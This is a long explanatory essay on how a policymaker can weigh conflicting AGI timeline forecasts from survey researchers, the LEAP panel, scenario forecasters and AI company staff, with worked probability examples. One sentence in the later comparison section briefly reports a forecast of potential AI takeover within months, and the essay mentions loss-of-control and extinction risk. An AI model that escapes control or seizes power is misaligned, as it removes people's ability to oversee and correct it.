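# How to reason when expert communities deeply disagree about AGI prospects

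## Who disagrees about AGI, by how much, and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means an AI system that matches or beats skilled people at most cognitive work. Nobody has a settled method for predicting when it will exist, and the people who study the question most closely give dates that are decades apart. A labour ministry official planning for AGI might get a forecast from one adviser that gives roughly even odds that AI will outdo top human experts at almost everything before 2028, and a survey of specialists from another whose median answer is 2050. A five-year review of professional training would report too late if AGI comes in 2027, while an emergency law passed next spring would be decades early if it comes in 2050. If the official waits for the experts to agree before deciding, they are in effect planning for the later date.

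Officials are already in this position. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, asked national security staff what they believe AI can do and how they weigh its risks, including losing control of advanced AI, against the strategic case for deploying it. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) compiles the main results.

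### Where the forecasts come from

Four groups supply most of the forecasts that reach such a person, and people enter each group by a different door.

Published machine-learning researchers qualify as experts by writing papers for the field's main conferences. AI Impacts, a research organisation, polls them every few years, whatever their views on AGI, and doesn't require them to show any skill at prediction. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who ran the 2022 and 2023 surveys, acknowledge in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress.

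Superforecasters, by contrast, are generalists who earned the title through accurate predictions in tournaments on geopolitical questions, and most have no special training in AI. Sixty of them sit on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing survey. Some, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, come from a tournament sponsored in the 2010s by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who took part in that tournament with his collaborators, is a co-author of LEAP.

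Safety researchers and scenario forecasters choose to work on AGI because they think it matters and may come soon. This self-selection matters when weighing their predictions that it will come soon. The best-known forecasts from this group come from the AI Futures Project, the small organisation behind *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might overtake humans.

The leaders and staff of AI companies are a group defined by employment. They see systems that nobody outside has used, and their salaries and shares depend on those systems. They usually speak individually, in interviews and essays, but in July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models, issued a joint statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories, who include OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Thinking Machines chief scientist John Schulman, ask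 the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

These groups share members. Company researchers publish at the same conferences as academics, so AI Impacts invites them to its surveys too. LEAP's "experts" include people from the AI industry alongside computer scientists, economists and policy specialists, so they don't represent any single group well. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher whose predictions in November 2026 attracted wide attention, both used to work at OpenAI. An official who treats "the researchers", "the safety people" and "the companies" as three separate sources will sometimes count the same person twice.

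### How AI Impacts polls researchers

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) surveyed researchers who had published in 2022 at six leading venues. The organisers found email addresses for 20,066 of them, or 92%. They put the list in random order and ran a pilot that offered payment to one batch of 1,003 people and none to another. After comparing the response rates, they offered everyone $50. 1,607 of the addresses failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778, or 15%, answered at least one question.

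With a response rate that low, the people who replied could be unusual. Grace and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates, but researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person on the list. Nobody can check from publication records whether people with strong opinions about AGI were more likely to answer.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half received fixed probabilities (10%, 50%, 90%) and supplied the years, while the other half received fixed years and supplied the probabilities. The organisers vary the wording because it makes a large difference to the answers. They then fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, which gives that person's probability that the milestone will have been reached by any given year. Finally, they averaged all the curves and took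 the year in which the average crosses 50% as the headline date. This can differ from the date that the middle respondent would give.

Each respondent to the survey sees one of two descriptions of human-level AI. "High-level machine intelligence" exists once machines, without human help, beat people at every task on both quality and cost. "Full automation of labour" exists once machines could beat people in the same way at every occupation. In both cases, respondents are told to consider what is feasible and ignore how fast anyone would adopt it. Those asked about tasks are also told to assume that science continues without major disruption.

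The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence barely changed between the 2016 survey (2061) and the 2022 survey (2060), then moved up to 2047 in the 2023 survey, with a 10% chance by 2027. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. The 50% dates for full automation of labour in the same three surveys were 2136, 2164 and 2116. The two descriptions sound nearly equivalent, and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why the dates differ by more than sixty years.

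The 2023 figures are no longer the newest for this group, because AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. They also predate most of the systems now in use. In early November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a more recent policy poll favour slowing or stopping frontier development. Researchers could hold that preference while expecting AGI at quite different dates.

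### How LEAP works and what its panel expects

AI Impacts surveys a fresh sample each time, whereas LEAP questions the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that little earlier work had systematically mapped the full range of views among experts and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, puts questions to more than 330 experts, the 60 superforecasters and members of the general public. Panelists give probabilities or quantities, many of them explain their reasons in writing, and the Institute reports each group's median answer. A big advantage of a fixed panel is that when the numbers change, the organisers can see whether individuals have changed their minds. With fresh samples, the change could come from having different respondents.

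The panel's forecasts for AGI come from its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and which the Institute wrote up in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Under its definition, AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions. It has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job. And running it may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote to the same write-up has a stiffer version, in which the system beats top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.)

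Panelists gave the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. This criterion is unusual because each panelist had to predict their colleagues' judgment as well as a technical event.

The median expert put that probability at 80%. If it happens, the median expert's date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

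People often quote "2050" without mentioning that it assumes AGI will arrive, and that assumption changes the answer. An expert who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives at all, believes there is a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so this expert thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive by the late 2050s. The arithmetic is rough because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other, but including the chance that AGI never arrives certainly makes the date later.

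Other answers in the same wave suggest that the panel's views are shifting. The organisers repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity ranks at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, halving the gap between the two groups in nine months. However, 74% of participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

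The panel also forecast how long a software task, measured in hours of human expert work, AI models will be able to complete reliably in tests by the organisation METR. The record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, so most of the progress the panel had expected by December had already happened. The median expert expected a model to manage eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on both dated milestones in this wave, although some people think of them as the sceptics in this debate.

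Two later waves covered other topics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports Wave 9, which covered catastrophes, cybercrime and authoritarian government. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports Wave 10, which ran until 7 July 2026 and covered health, wealth and life satisfaction. Many questions in both waves asked what would follow from a given speed of AI progress. Neither report includes a new date for AGI, so the spring figures remain the panel's latest.

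### The forecasts side by side

At the AI Futures Project, a handful of people instead build models of AI progress, argue over them and publish their own probabilities. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) moved their forecast dates much earlier, mainly in response to new estimates from METR of how fast one company is advancing. They forecast two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human team without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

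They now think the first of these will likely arrive in 2027, and give a 35–65% chance that the second will arrive before 2028. The forecast for the automated researcher assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. It draws on several separate extrapolations as well as the team's main model, and these give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

| Group | Date | Sample | What has to happen | Forecast |
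|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published machine-learning researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | 1,714 authors | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| The same survey, other wording | October 2023 | 774 authors | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2116 |
| Mixed experts on LEAP (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Panel of over 330 | A commercial system beats 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050, if AGI comes before 2100 |
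| Superforecasters on LEAP (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Panel of 60 | As above | Median 2047, if AGI comes before 2100 |
| Scenario forecasters (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Six authors | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| AI company staff (*Pacing the Frontier*) | July 2026 | 1,171 signatories | AI research becomes automated | "Could be close"; no year |

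The bottom row differs from the others because its signatories endorsed a request about policy and gave no probabilities. They write that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed things up. Some go further in their own comments. Shengjia Zhao, who is quoted alongside the statement, thinks the leading companies will soon have AI that outdoes the most able humans by nearly any measure of intelligence. An official can learn from the statement that a great many insiders take rapid progress seriously, but it would be a mistake to turn it into a median forecast.

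The year 2047 appears twice in the table by coincidence. One row gives the year an averaged curve crosses 50%, and the other gives the median answer of a panel that had first assumed AGI would come this century.

Comparing probabilities for one date is more helpful than comparing years. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave human-level AI a chance of about 10% by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project gives its own, very demanding milestone a 35–65% chance by then. The median expert on LEAP gives about 20%, but for a date twelve years later. The dispute is therefore over whether something enormous has perhaps one chance in ten of happening within about a year, or one in two. That difference matters a lot for planning, but the views are closer than "2027 against 2050" suggests, since nobody in the table rules out the early date and the AI Futures Project's range leaves a substantial chance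 of a later one.

Most of the disagreement is between the AI Futures Project and the survey respondents. LEAP's experts and superforecasters differ by only three years. The typical LEAP expert's own uncertainty is about as large as the full gap between the groups, with the middle half of that expert's probability spanning the 26 years from 2039 to 2065.

Timing may also explain some of the gap. The LEAP panelists answered six months before the AI Futures Project published its revision. Less than three months before that revision, even Kokotajlo, the team member who expected AGI soonest, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%. Others changed their views in the same weeks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a round-up of 18 November, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano sees a potential takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months and that the podcaster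 Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 2030, though he adds that there are many sceptics. We don't know how the LEAP panel would answer today, but three-quarters of its members barely changed their answers to a related question over nine months, so the panel is unlikely to have moved its forecast to 2027.

### Four terms, and the position of an outsider

Philosophers who study disagreement use a few terms that make this kind of problem easier to handle. The example of a brown stain on a bedroom ceiling is enough to introduce them.

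A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. If someone would bet at 70 to 30 that a stain comes from a leaking pipe rather than the roof, their credence that the pipe is the cause is 70%.

*First-order evidence* bears directly on the question. If the stain grows after someone takes a shower and stays the same after rain, that is first-order evidence that the pipe is leaking. For AGI, it includes trends in test scores, growth in computing power and METR's measurements of task length.

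*Higher-order evidence* is evidence about how reliably someone, possibly oneself, has assessed the first-order evidence. Suppose the householder learns that the plumber who blamed the pipe got the last three leaks in the street wrong. The householder now has less reason to trust the plumber's opinion, even though nothing about the ceiling has changed. A forecaster's past accuracy and financial stake in the answer are both higher-order evidence.

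An *epistemic peer* is someone you judged, before learning that you disagreed, to be as well informed as you are and as likely to be right on the question. The householder's sister is a peer because she lives in the same house, has looked at the same stain and knows equally little about plumbing. The judgement must come before the disagreement, because otherwise anyone could stop counting someone as a peer simply for disagreeing.

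Much of the philosophical debate concerns how far two peers who disagree should each move towards the other's view. The official is usually more like a householder whose plumber, roofer and surveyor contradict one another. Someone who has never trained a model, and has an afternoon to read about it, is less likely to be right about AGI than people who have spent years on the question. The official therefore has to decide whom to believe, and how much, because they have no well-founded opinion of their own to defend or to average with the others.

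An outsider can often judge higher-order evidence about as well as an insider can. For example, someone without a doctorate can check whether an old prediction came true or notice that two advisers have read the same report.

The AGI case is harder than the ceiling because householders know which trade deals with pipes, but no single trade deals with everything that determines when AGI arrives. The date depends on algorithms, investment, chip supply, regulation and perhaps war, and no group in the table has shown mastery of all of these. Even machine-learning researchers are outsiders on some of them.

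Officials are not always outsiders, either. A few come from AI companies and can claim to be the forecasters' technical peers. Many others know more than any forecaster about how long it takes to connect a data centre to the grid or pass a law. That knowledge bears more on how quickly AGI would change a country than on when AGI becomes feasible, which is what AI Impacts asks about.

The official would naturally start by checking that the groups are answering the same question and finding out what their disagreement depends on. The next step is to look at how each group's earlier forecasts turned out, allow for bias, selection and inside information, and work out how many independent sources the groups amount to. The official can then decide how far to defer to them, combine their forecasts into one probability, and choose a plan that is tolerable if that probability turns out to be wrong.

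## Checking that the groups are answering the same question

The 2023 AI Impacts survey randomly assigned each researcher one of two descriptions of human-level AI, so the two groups should have held much the same opinions. Yet the group asked when AI could do every task gave a 50% chance by 2047, while the group asked about every occupation gave a 50% chance by 2116. That 69-year gap is about three times the gap between 2027 and 2050, the dates people usually quote to show how badly experts disagree. Before treating two communities as opponents, an official has to find out how far they would agree if asked the same question.

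### Every task or every occupation

The two dates seem incompatible. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do any job, or come very close. Grace and colleagues make this point themselves. If the two descriptions refer to the same event, the gap is a framing effect, a change in people's answers caused by how the question is asked.

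Grace and colleagues offer some possible causes for the gap between the answers to the two questions. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so people answering the occupation question may have allowed for wars or other disasters. The occupation question also came at the end of a series, after respondents had given dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs such as surgery may well lead people to give a later date for "all occupations". In the preprint of the same paper, Grace and colleagues add that some people may have thought of jobs, but not tasks, as involving physical work. Others may have imagined employers adopting the machines, although the question told them not to.

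The official has probably heard only the earlier date, the one for tasks. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at 20 articles that cited the survey. Of the seven that gave at least one of the two dates, six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

In the survey's second experiment, some people supplied years and others supplied probabilities. Anyone with a settled opinion should give matching answers either way, but the raw medians that Adamczewski reports don't match.

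| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within a longer period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 20 | 30% | 50% within 40 years |
| Machines can do every occupation | 70 | 2% | 10% within 50 years |

On the question about tasks, the typical respondent asked for a year expected a 50% chance in 20 years. The typical respondent asked for a probability gave only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40. Grace and colleagues find the same doubling in their fitted curves, which cross 50% after 17 years for the group asked for years and 34 for the group asked for probabilities, or in roughly 2040 and 2057. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed the effect too. Nobody knows which format gives more accurate answers, so the organisers weight them equally, and the widely cited date of 2047 is a compromise between the two.

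The two effects also add up. The typical researcher gave machines a 30% chance of mastering every task within 20 years and a 2% chance of mastering every occupation in the same period.

This affects how to interpret LEAP, whose organisers asked panelists for the year in which they expected AGI. In the AI Impacts survey, that format produced the earlier dates. If LEAP's panelists respond the same way, which nobody has shown, they would have sounded more sceptical if the organisers had asked for the chance of AGI by 2040 or 2050.

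Formats can matter far more when the probabilities are small. The Forecasting Research Institute found an extreme case in its work on human extinction, introduced in 2023 in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. It asked 912 college graduates for the chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, it first listed events with known odds, such as dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000) or a newborn growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median became 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

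The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which of them changed people's answers. People who have just read about lightning may pick a number close to its odds, and people facing a box marked "%" may rarely think of writing anything below 1. The Institute also ran this test on members of the public, most of whom had probably never put a number on extinction before. Experts and superforecasters may have firmer views. Even so, their medians, given as percentages, were 6% and 1% respectively, and a sixfold difference looks small beside the effect of the format. An official should be wary of any survey that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one or two per cent. AGI forecasts of 10% or 50% are probably safer, since people use percentages of that size all the time.

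### Forecasting a vote

In the examples so far, researchers changed the question deliberately, but in LEAP's first report it changed by accident somewhere between the survey form and the summary.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about three scenarios for AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid. In the rapid one, AI can write prize-worthy novels, outcompete any human software engineer and compress years of research into weeks. When the institute released *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) in November 2025, it wrote that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the world most closely matching this scenario. But it had asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. They were therefore forecasting a vote share, which can differ from the scenario's probability. Similarly, a pollster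 who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 95% sure that she will win.

Yarrow Bouchard, a reader of the report, spotted the problem. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, gives the fullest account of it and shows that the vote share an expert predicts for a scenario can differ from the probability she gives it, even when she reasons perfectly. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens, and 15% to do so even if it doesn't, because people read scenarios differently. The average vote share she should expect is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15% = 22.5%. She writes down 23%, and a reader of the original report would think she finds rapid progress more than twice as likely as she does. A colleague who gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects the panel to vote unanimously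 and correctly would write down the same number.

The best answer also depends on how the organisers score it. LEAP penalises the square of the error, which rewards giving the average. If it penalised the size of the error instead, the expert in this example should write 15%. Few people would work this out during a survey, and the question was three and a half pages long. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said afterwards that he had misread it. He is unlikely to have been the only one, so the 23% probably combines answers to different questions.

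The Institute accepted the criticism and corrected the three affected passages. The report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. This describes the question accurately, but it doesn't show what each person had in mind when answering. Ezra Karger, a co-author, defended asking experts to predict the panel's vote. People in 2030 may still disagree about whether progress was rapid, he argued, but the organisers can count the votes and score the forecasts. He also pointed out that the report's main findings rest on many other questions. titotal accepts both points, noting that the problem affects one of 18 questions, and suggests asking people directly for their probability and then adding a question about the vote that can be scored. The official can disregard the 23% figure and still use the rest of the report.

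LEAP's newer question about AGI also relies on a vote, but this is less of a problem because the answer is an actual probability, though only of how the vote will go. A panelist who expects colleagues to be slow to admit that AGI has arrived should give a later date than the one on which they think it will arrive.

### Three definitions compared

The milestones also differ. The table below compares the definition of AGI from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP with the two milestones that Lifland and colleagues forecast. Its descriptions of those two milestones also draw on the fuller ones in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

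| | LEAP's AGI | Superhuman AI researcher | Top-expert-dominating AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every mainly non-physical occupation | AI research and development | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Human standard | 90th-percentile professional, as of 2025 | The best human researchers, working without AI | Top human experts |
| Share of the work | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks | Enough for a company to prefer AI alone | Virtually all |
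| Cost | At most five times that of human labour | No cap in the short definition | No cap in the short definition |
| Availability | On sale | May exist inside one company | May exist inside one company |
| Who decides | A majority of LEAP panelists | No judge named | No judge named |
| Condition on the date | AGI arrives before 2100 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Presumably the same |

The superhuman AI researcher is by far the narrowest milestone. A company could have one without having any system that can run a payroll department or argue a case in court. A LEAP panelist could therefore, without contradiction, accept that AI research will be automated in 2027 and give a much later year for AGI. The AI Futures Project expects automated researchers to produce the remaining abilities soon afterwards, but that is a prediction and doesn't follow from the definition. When describing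 its 2025 model, the project itself warned that the step from research ability to general ability is "very rough".

Top-expert-dominating AI is much closer to LEAP's milestone. Its human standard is higher than LEAP's, so a system that met it would almost certainly pass LEAP's test of ability. (The stricter wording in LEAP's footnote describes nearly the same milestone.) Such a system could still fail LEAP's other tests, for instance if it cost 50 times as much as a human professional or if its developer kept it for internal use.

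Small changes in wording can also move a milestone. In 2025 the AI Futures Project described the superhuman AI researcher as making all human researchers obsolete, whereas the November 2026 definition only requires a company to prefer it to the best human team. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence distinguishes AI "parity" in a field, when losing the AI would slow the work more than losing the people would, from "supremacy", when removing the people would speed the work up. AI already has supremacy in chess, where a human partner only hinders the computer. The 2025 wording is closer to supremacy, while the 2026 wording resembles parity, measured against an exceptionally strong human team.

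The post's guess is that AI research will take up to a year to get from one to the other. That would hardly matter to someone who expects AGI in 2050. But when forecasts are only a few years out, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median, according to the post.

The forecasts also rest on different conditions, shown in the bottom row. Lifland and colleagues assume no such slowdown, but they are also calling for an industry-wide pause. If the industry does pause, their forecast will no longer apply, and nobody could count it as wrong. LEAP's panelists, by contrast, had to allow for regulation, pauses and anything else that might delay a commercial product. An official who wants to know what will happen has to adjust the AI Futures Project's numbers for the possibility of such delays.

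### The spread inside each group

Even when everyone answers the same question, a group's median can hide wide disagreement within the group. Adamczewski combined the AI Impacts answers on tasks and occupations into one estimate, in which the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. For 2048, a quarter of the experts gave a chance of 1% or less, and another quarter gave 60% or more.

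Those 59 percentage points are more than the gap between the groups' headline figures for the end of 2027, which are about 10% from the surveyed researchers and 35–65% from the AI Futures Project. The comparison is loose because the dates and milestones differ, but it shows that "what researchers think" covers most of the range under dispute.

Adamczewski acknowledges that some of this spread comes from mixing wordings and formats, and notes that a purist might call expert opinion unstable rather than divided. But the spread remains when wording and format are held constant. Among researchers who estimated the chance of machines mastering every task within 20 years, the 15th percentile answer was 4% and the 85th percentile answer was 75%.

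AI Impacts draws a narrow shaded band around its average curve to show how precisely the survey measured the average. The band is narrow because thousands of people took part, but a casual reader may mistake it for the range of expert opinion. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost the whole chart.

AI researchers seem to underestimate how much they differ. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when human-level AI would arrive, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% answered "a lot".

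LEAP shows a similar pattern. Across the questions where panelists could express uncertainty, disagreement between forecasters accounts for 51% of the total variation and each forecaster's own uncertainty for the other 49%. For example, the most optimistic quarter of experts thought drugs discovered with AI would bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter put the share below 10%. Yet as groups, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave much the same answers. The official therefore learns very little about when an adviser expects AGI from knowing that the adviser is an economist, and little about what other AI researchers think from talking to one of them.

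### Converting two forecasts to one milestone

To compare two forecasts fairly, the official can work through the same steps each time:

1. Copy out the milestone in full from the survey form or the forecasters' own definition, since headlines usually shorten it.
2. Note what the forecasters had to supply, whether a year, a probability by some date, or a guess about other people's votes.
3. List the conditions, and estimate how likely each one is to hold.
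4. Choose one milestone and one date. State how much time you assume will pass between that milestone and the one in each forecast.
5. Repeat the calculation with a different lag, to see whether the answer depends on it.

To compare the AI Futures Project with the median LEAP expert, we can use top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 as the common milestone. The AI Futures Project gives a range of 35–65%, with a midpoint of 50%. If there is a 20% chance of a deliberate slowdown strong enough to rule out the milestone by then, the forecast becomes 0.8 × 50% = 40%.

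LEAP doesn't publish a figure for 2027, so we have to estimate it from the median expert's 25% chance by 2039. If that chance builds up evenly from the spring of 2026, it reaches about 3% by the end of 2027 and 7% by the end of 2029. Multiplying by the median expert's 80% chance that AGI comes this century lowers these figures to about 2% and 5%.

LEAP's AGI might lag top-expert-dominating AI by two years, one for the cost to fall and a product to go on sale, and another for most of the panel to agree that it qualifies. If so, a 5% chance of LEAP's AGI by the end of 2029 is equivalent to a 5% chance of top-expert-dominating AI by the end of 2027.

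| Chance before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues | Median LEAP expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own milestone, own conditions | 50% | 3% | 47 points |
| Own milestone, conditions removed | 40% | 2% | 38 points |
| Top-expert-dominating AI, with a two-year lag | 40% | 5% | 35 points |

About three-quarters of the gap remains, and most of the reduction comes from the assumed chance of a slowdown. Matching the definitions narrows the gap by only three points. With a lag of five years, LEAP's figure rises to about 10% and the gap is still 30 points. The 20% chance of a slowdown, both lags, and the assumption that LEAP's probability builds up evenly are all guesses, so the official should try other values.

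Running the calculation backwards shows more clearly how little the definitions explain. The median LEAP expert doesn't reach 40% until 2050. If the different milestones accounted for the whole remaining gap, AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would have to exist for about 23 years before it was cheap enough, on sale and recognised by most of the panel. Starting from the bottom of the AI Futures Project's range, the wait would still be about 16 years. It is hard to believe that companies would take anywhere near that long to sell such a system, or that the panel would take that long to notice it.

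## Finding what the disagreement rests on

Even when definitions and conditions are matched, the AI Futures Project and the median LEAP expert differ by about 35 percentage points. People who agree on the question may have seen different evidence, interpreted the same evidence differently, started from different probabilities before seeing any evidence, or required different amounts of proof before calling something likely. The official needs to know which of these explains the gap, because it affects how much weight the other side's estimate should get.

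*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the premises of the wider dispute about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Moral premises affect what people want done about AGI but not when it will arrive, so the official can set them aside when comparing dates.

### Four reasons for giving different numbers

Disagreement is easiest to deal with when it rests on different evidence. In November 2026 METR reported on three months its staff had spent inside Anthropic. According to Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI itself probably caused most of the current acceleration. Patel (2026) cites the report in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* while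 explaining why he changed his mind. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. LEAP's panelists gave their dates for AGI in the spring, before the report came out. In a case like this the better-informed forecast should count for much more, and the official can often do better still by asking to see the evidence. If both sides have read it and still disagree, something else is causing the disagreement.

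Often both sides have read the same evidence. Anthropic publishes a chart showing how much of its work AI does at each of several levels of automation, and some readers took it as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and co-author of the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, disagreed. He points out that many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects AI research to go the same way, with AI taking over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task and people remaining the bottleneck in the work between tasks.

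Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then both at the research group Epoch AI, had a similar dispute. A second-hand *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that Erdil expected AI to transform economic growth in 30 to 35 years or more, and Barnett in 10 to 15. Both were looking at AI's uneven progress across abilities, which Erdil took to mean that acting independently is a much harder problem than specialised reasoning. When two informed people draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, it is probably less clear than either of them believes. The official should give both readings real weight unless there is a separate reason to trust Erdil or Barnett more.

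People who read the evidence identically can still disagree because they started from different probabilities. Suppose two advisers, Ana and Ben, agree that everything seen so far is 12 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2035 as in one where it doesn't. Ana started at 11%, which is odds of about 0.12 to 1. Multiplying by 12 gives odds of about 1.5 to 1, or 60%. Ben started at 2%, and the same calculation gives him 20%. The gap between 60% and 20% comes entirely from their starting probabilities, but someone who heard only those two figures would think they disagreed about the state of AI.

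Williams, who leans towards the sceptics, thinks low initial probabilities partly explain their view, because crazy things rarely happen and the other side predicts the largest and fastest transformation in history within a few years. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start from identical probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's conclusions and rationality cannot end up disagreeing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites the theorem but calls the assumption of identical initial probabilities problematic.

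If starting points are the cause, the official should adopt the adviser's reading of the evidence but not the adviser's conclusion. An official who had started at 5% would multiply the odds by the factor of 12 and arrive at 39%. Ana's 60% would count for more only if the official had some reason to prefer her starting point. Few advisers can say where they started, and those who can may have chosen the number afterwards, but it is still worth asking what they would have said in 2015.

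People also differ in how much proof they demand. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. You know that one side has a star and two sides don't, but you know nothing about the other three. If you're asked how confident you are that a star will come up and you count only the side you're sure of, the answer is 1/6. If you're asked whether a star could come up, you might count every side that may have one and answer 4/6. Two advisers may know exactly the same things about AI, but one reports only what someone has demonstrated and the other reports whatever nobody can rule out. In that case, neither adviser's number is a reason to revise the other's. The official should ask both advisers for both figures.

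### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out which differences mattered most in the related dispute about whether AI will destroy humanity. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify why. AI experts and superforecasters had still disagreed widely after a 2022 tournament, and one explanation was that the participants hadn't spent enough time on the subject.

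In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how the Institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about the risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The Institute found the concerned participants, all domain experts, through the effective altruism movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

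Both groups forecast the probability of an "existential catastrophe" caused by AI by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that keeps world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with even that small drop. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

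Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of this, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. These people weren't unusually stubborn either. Among researchers describing their own adversarial collaborations in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated.

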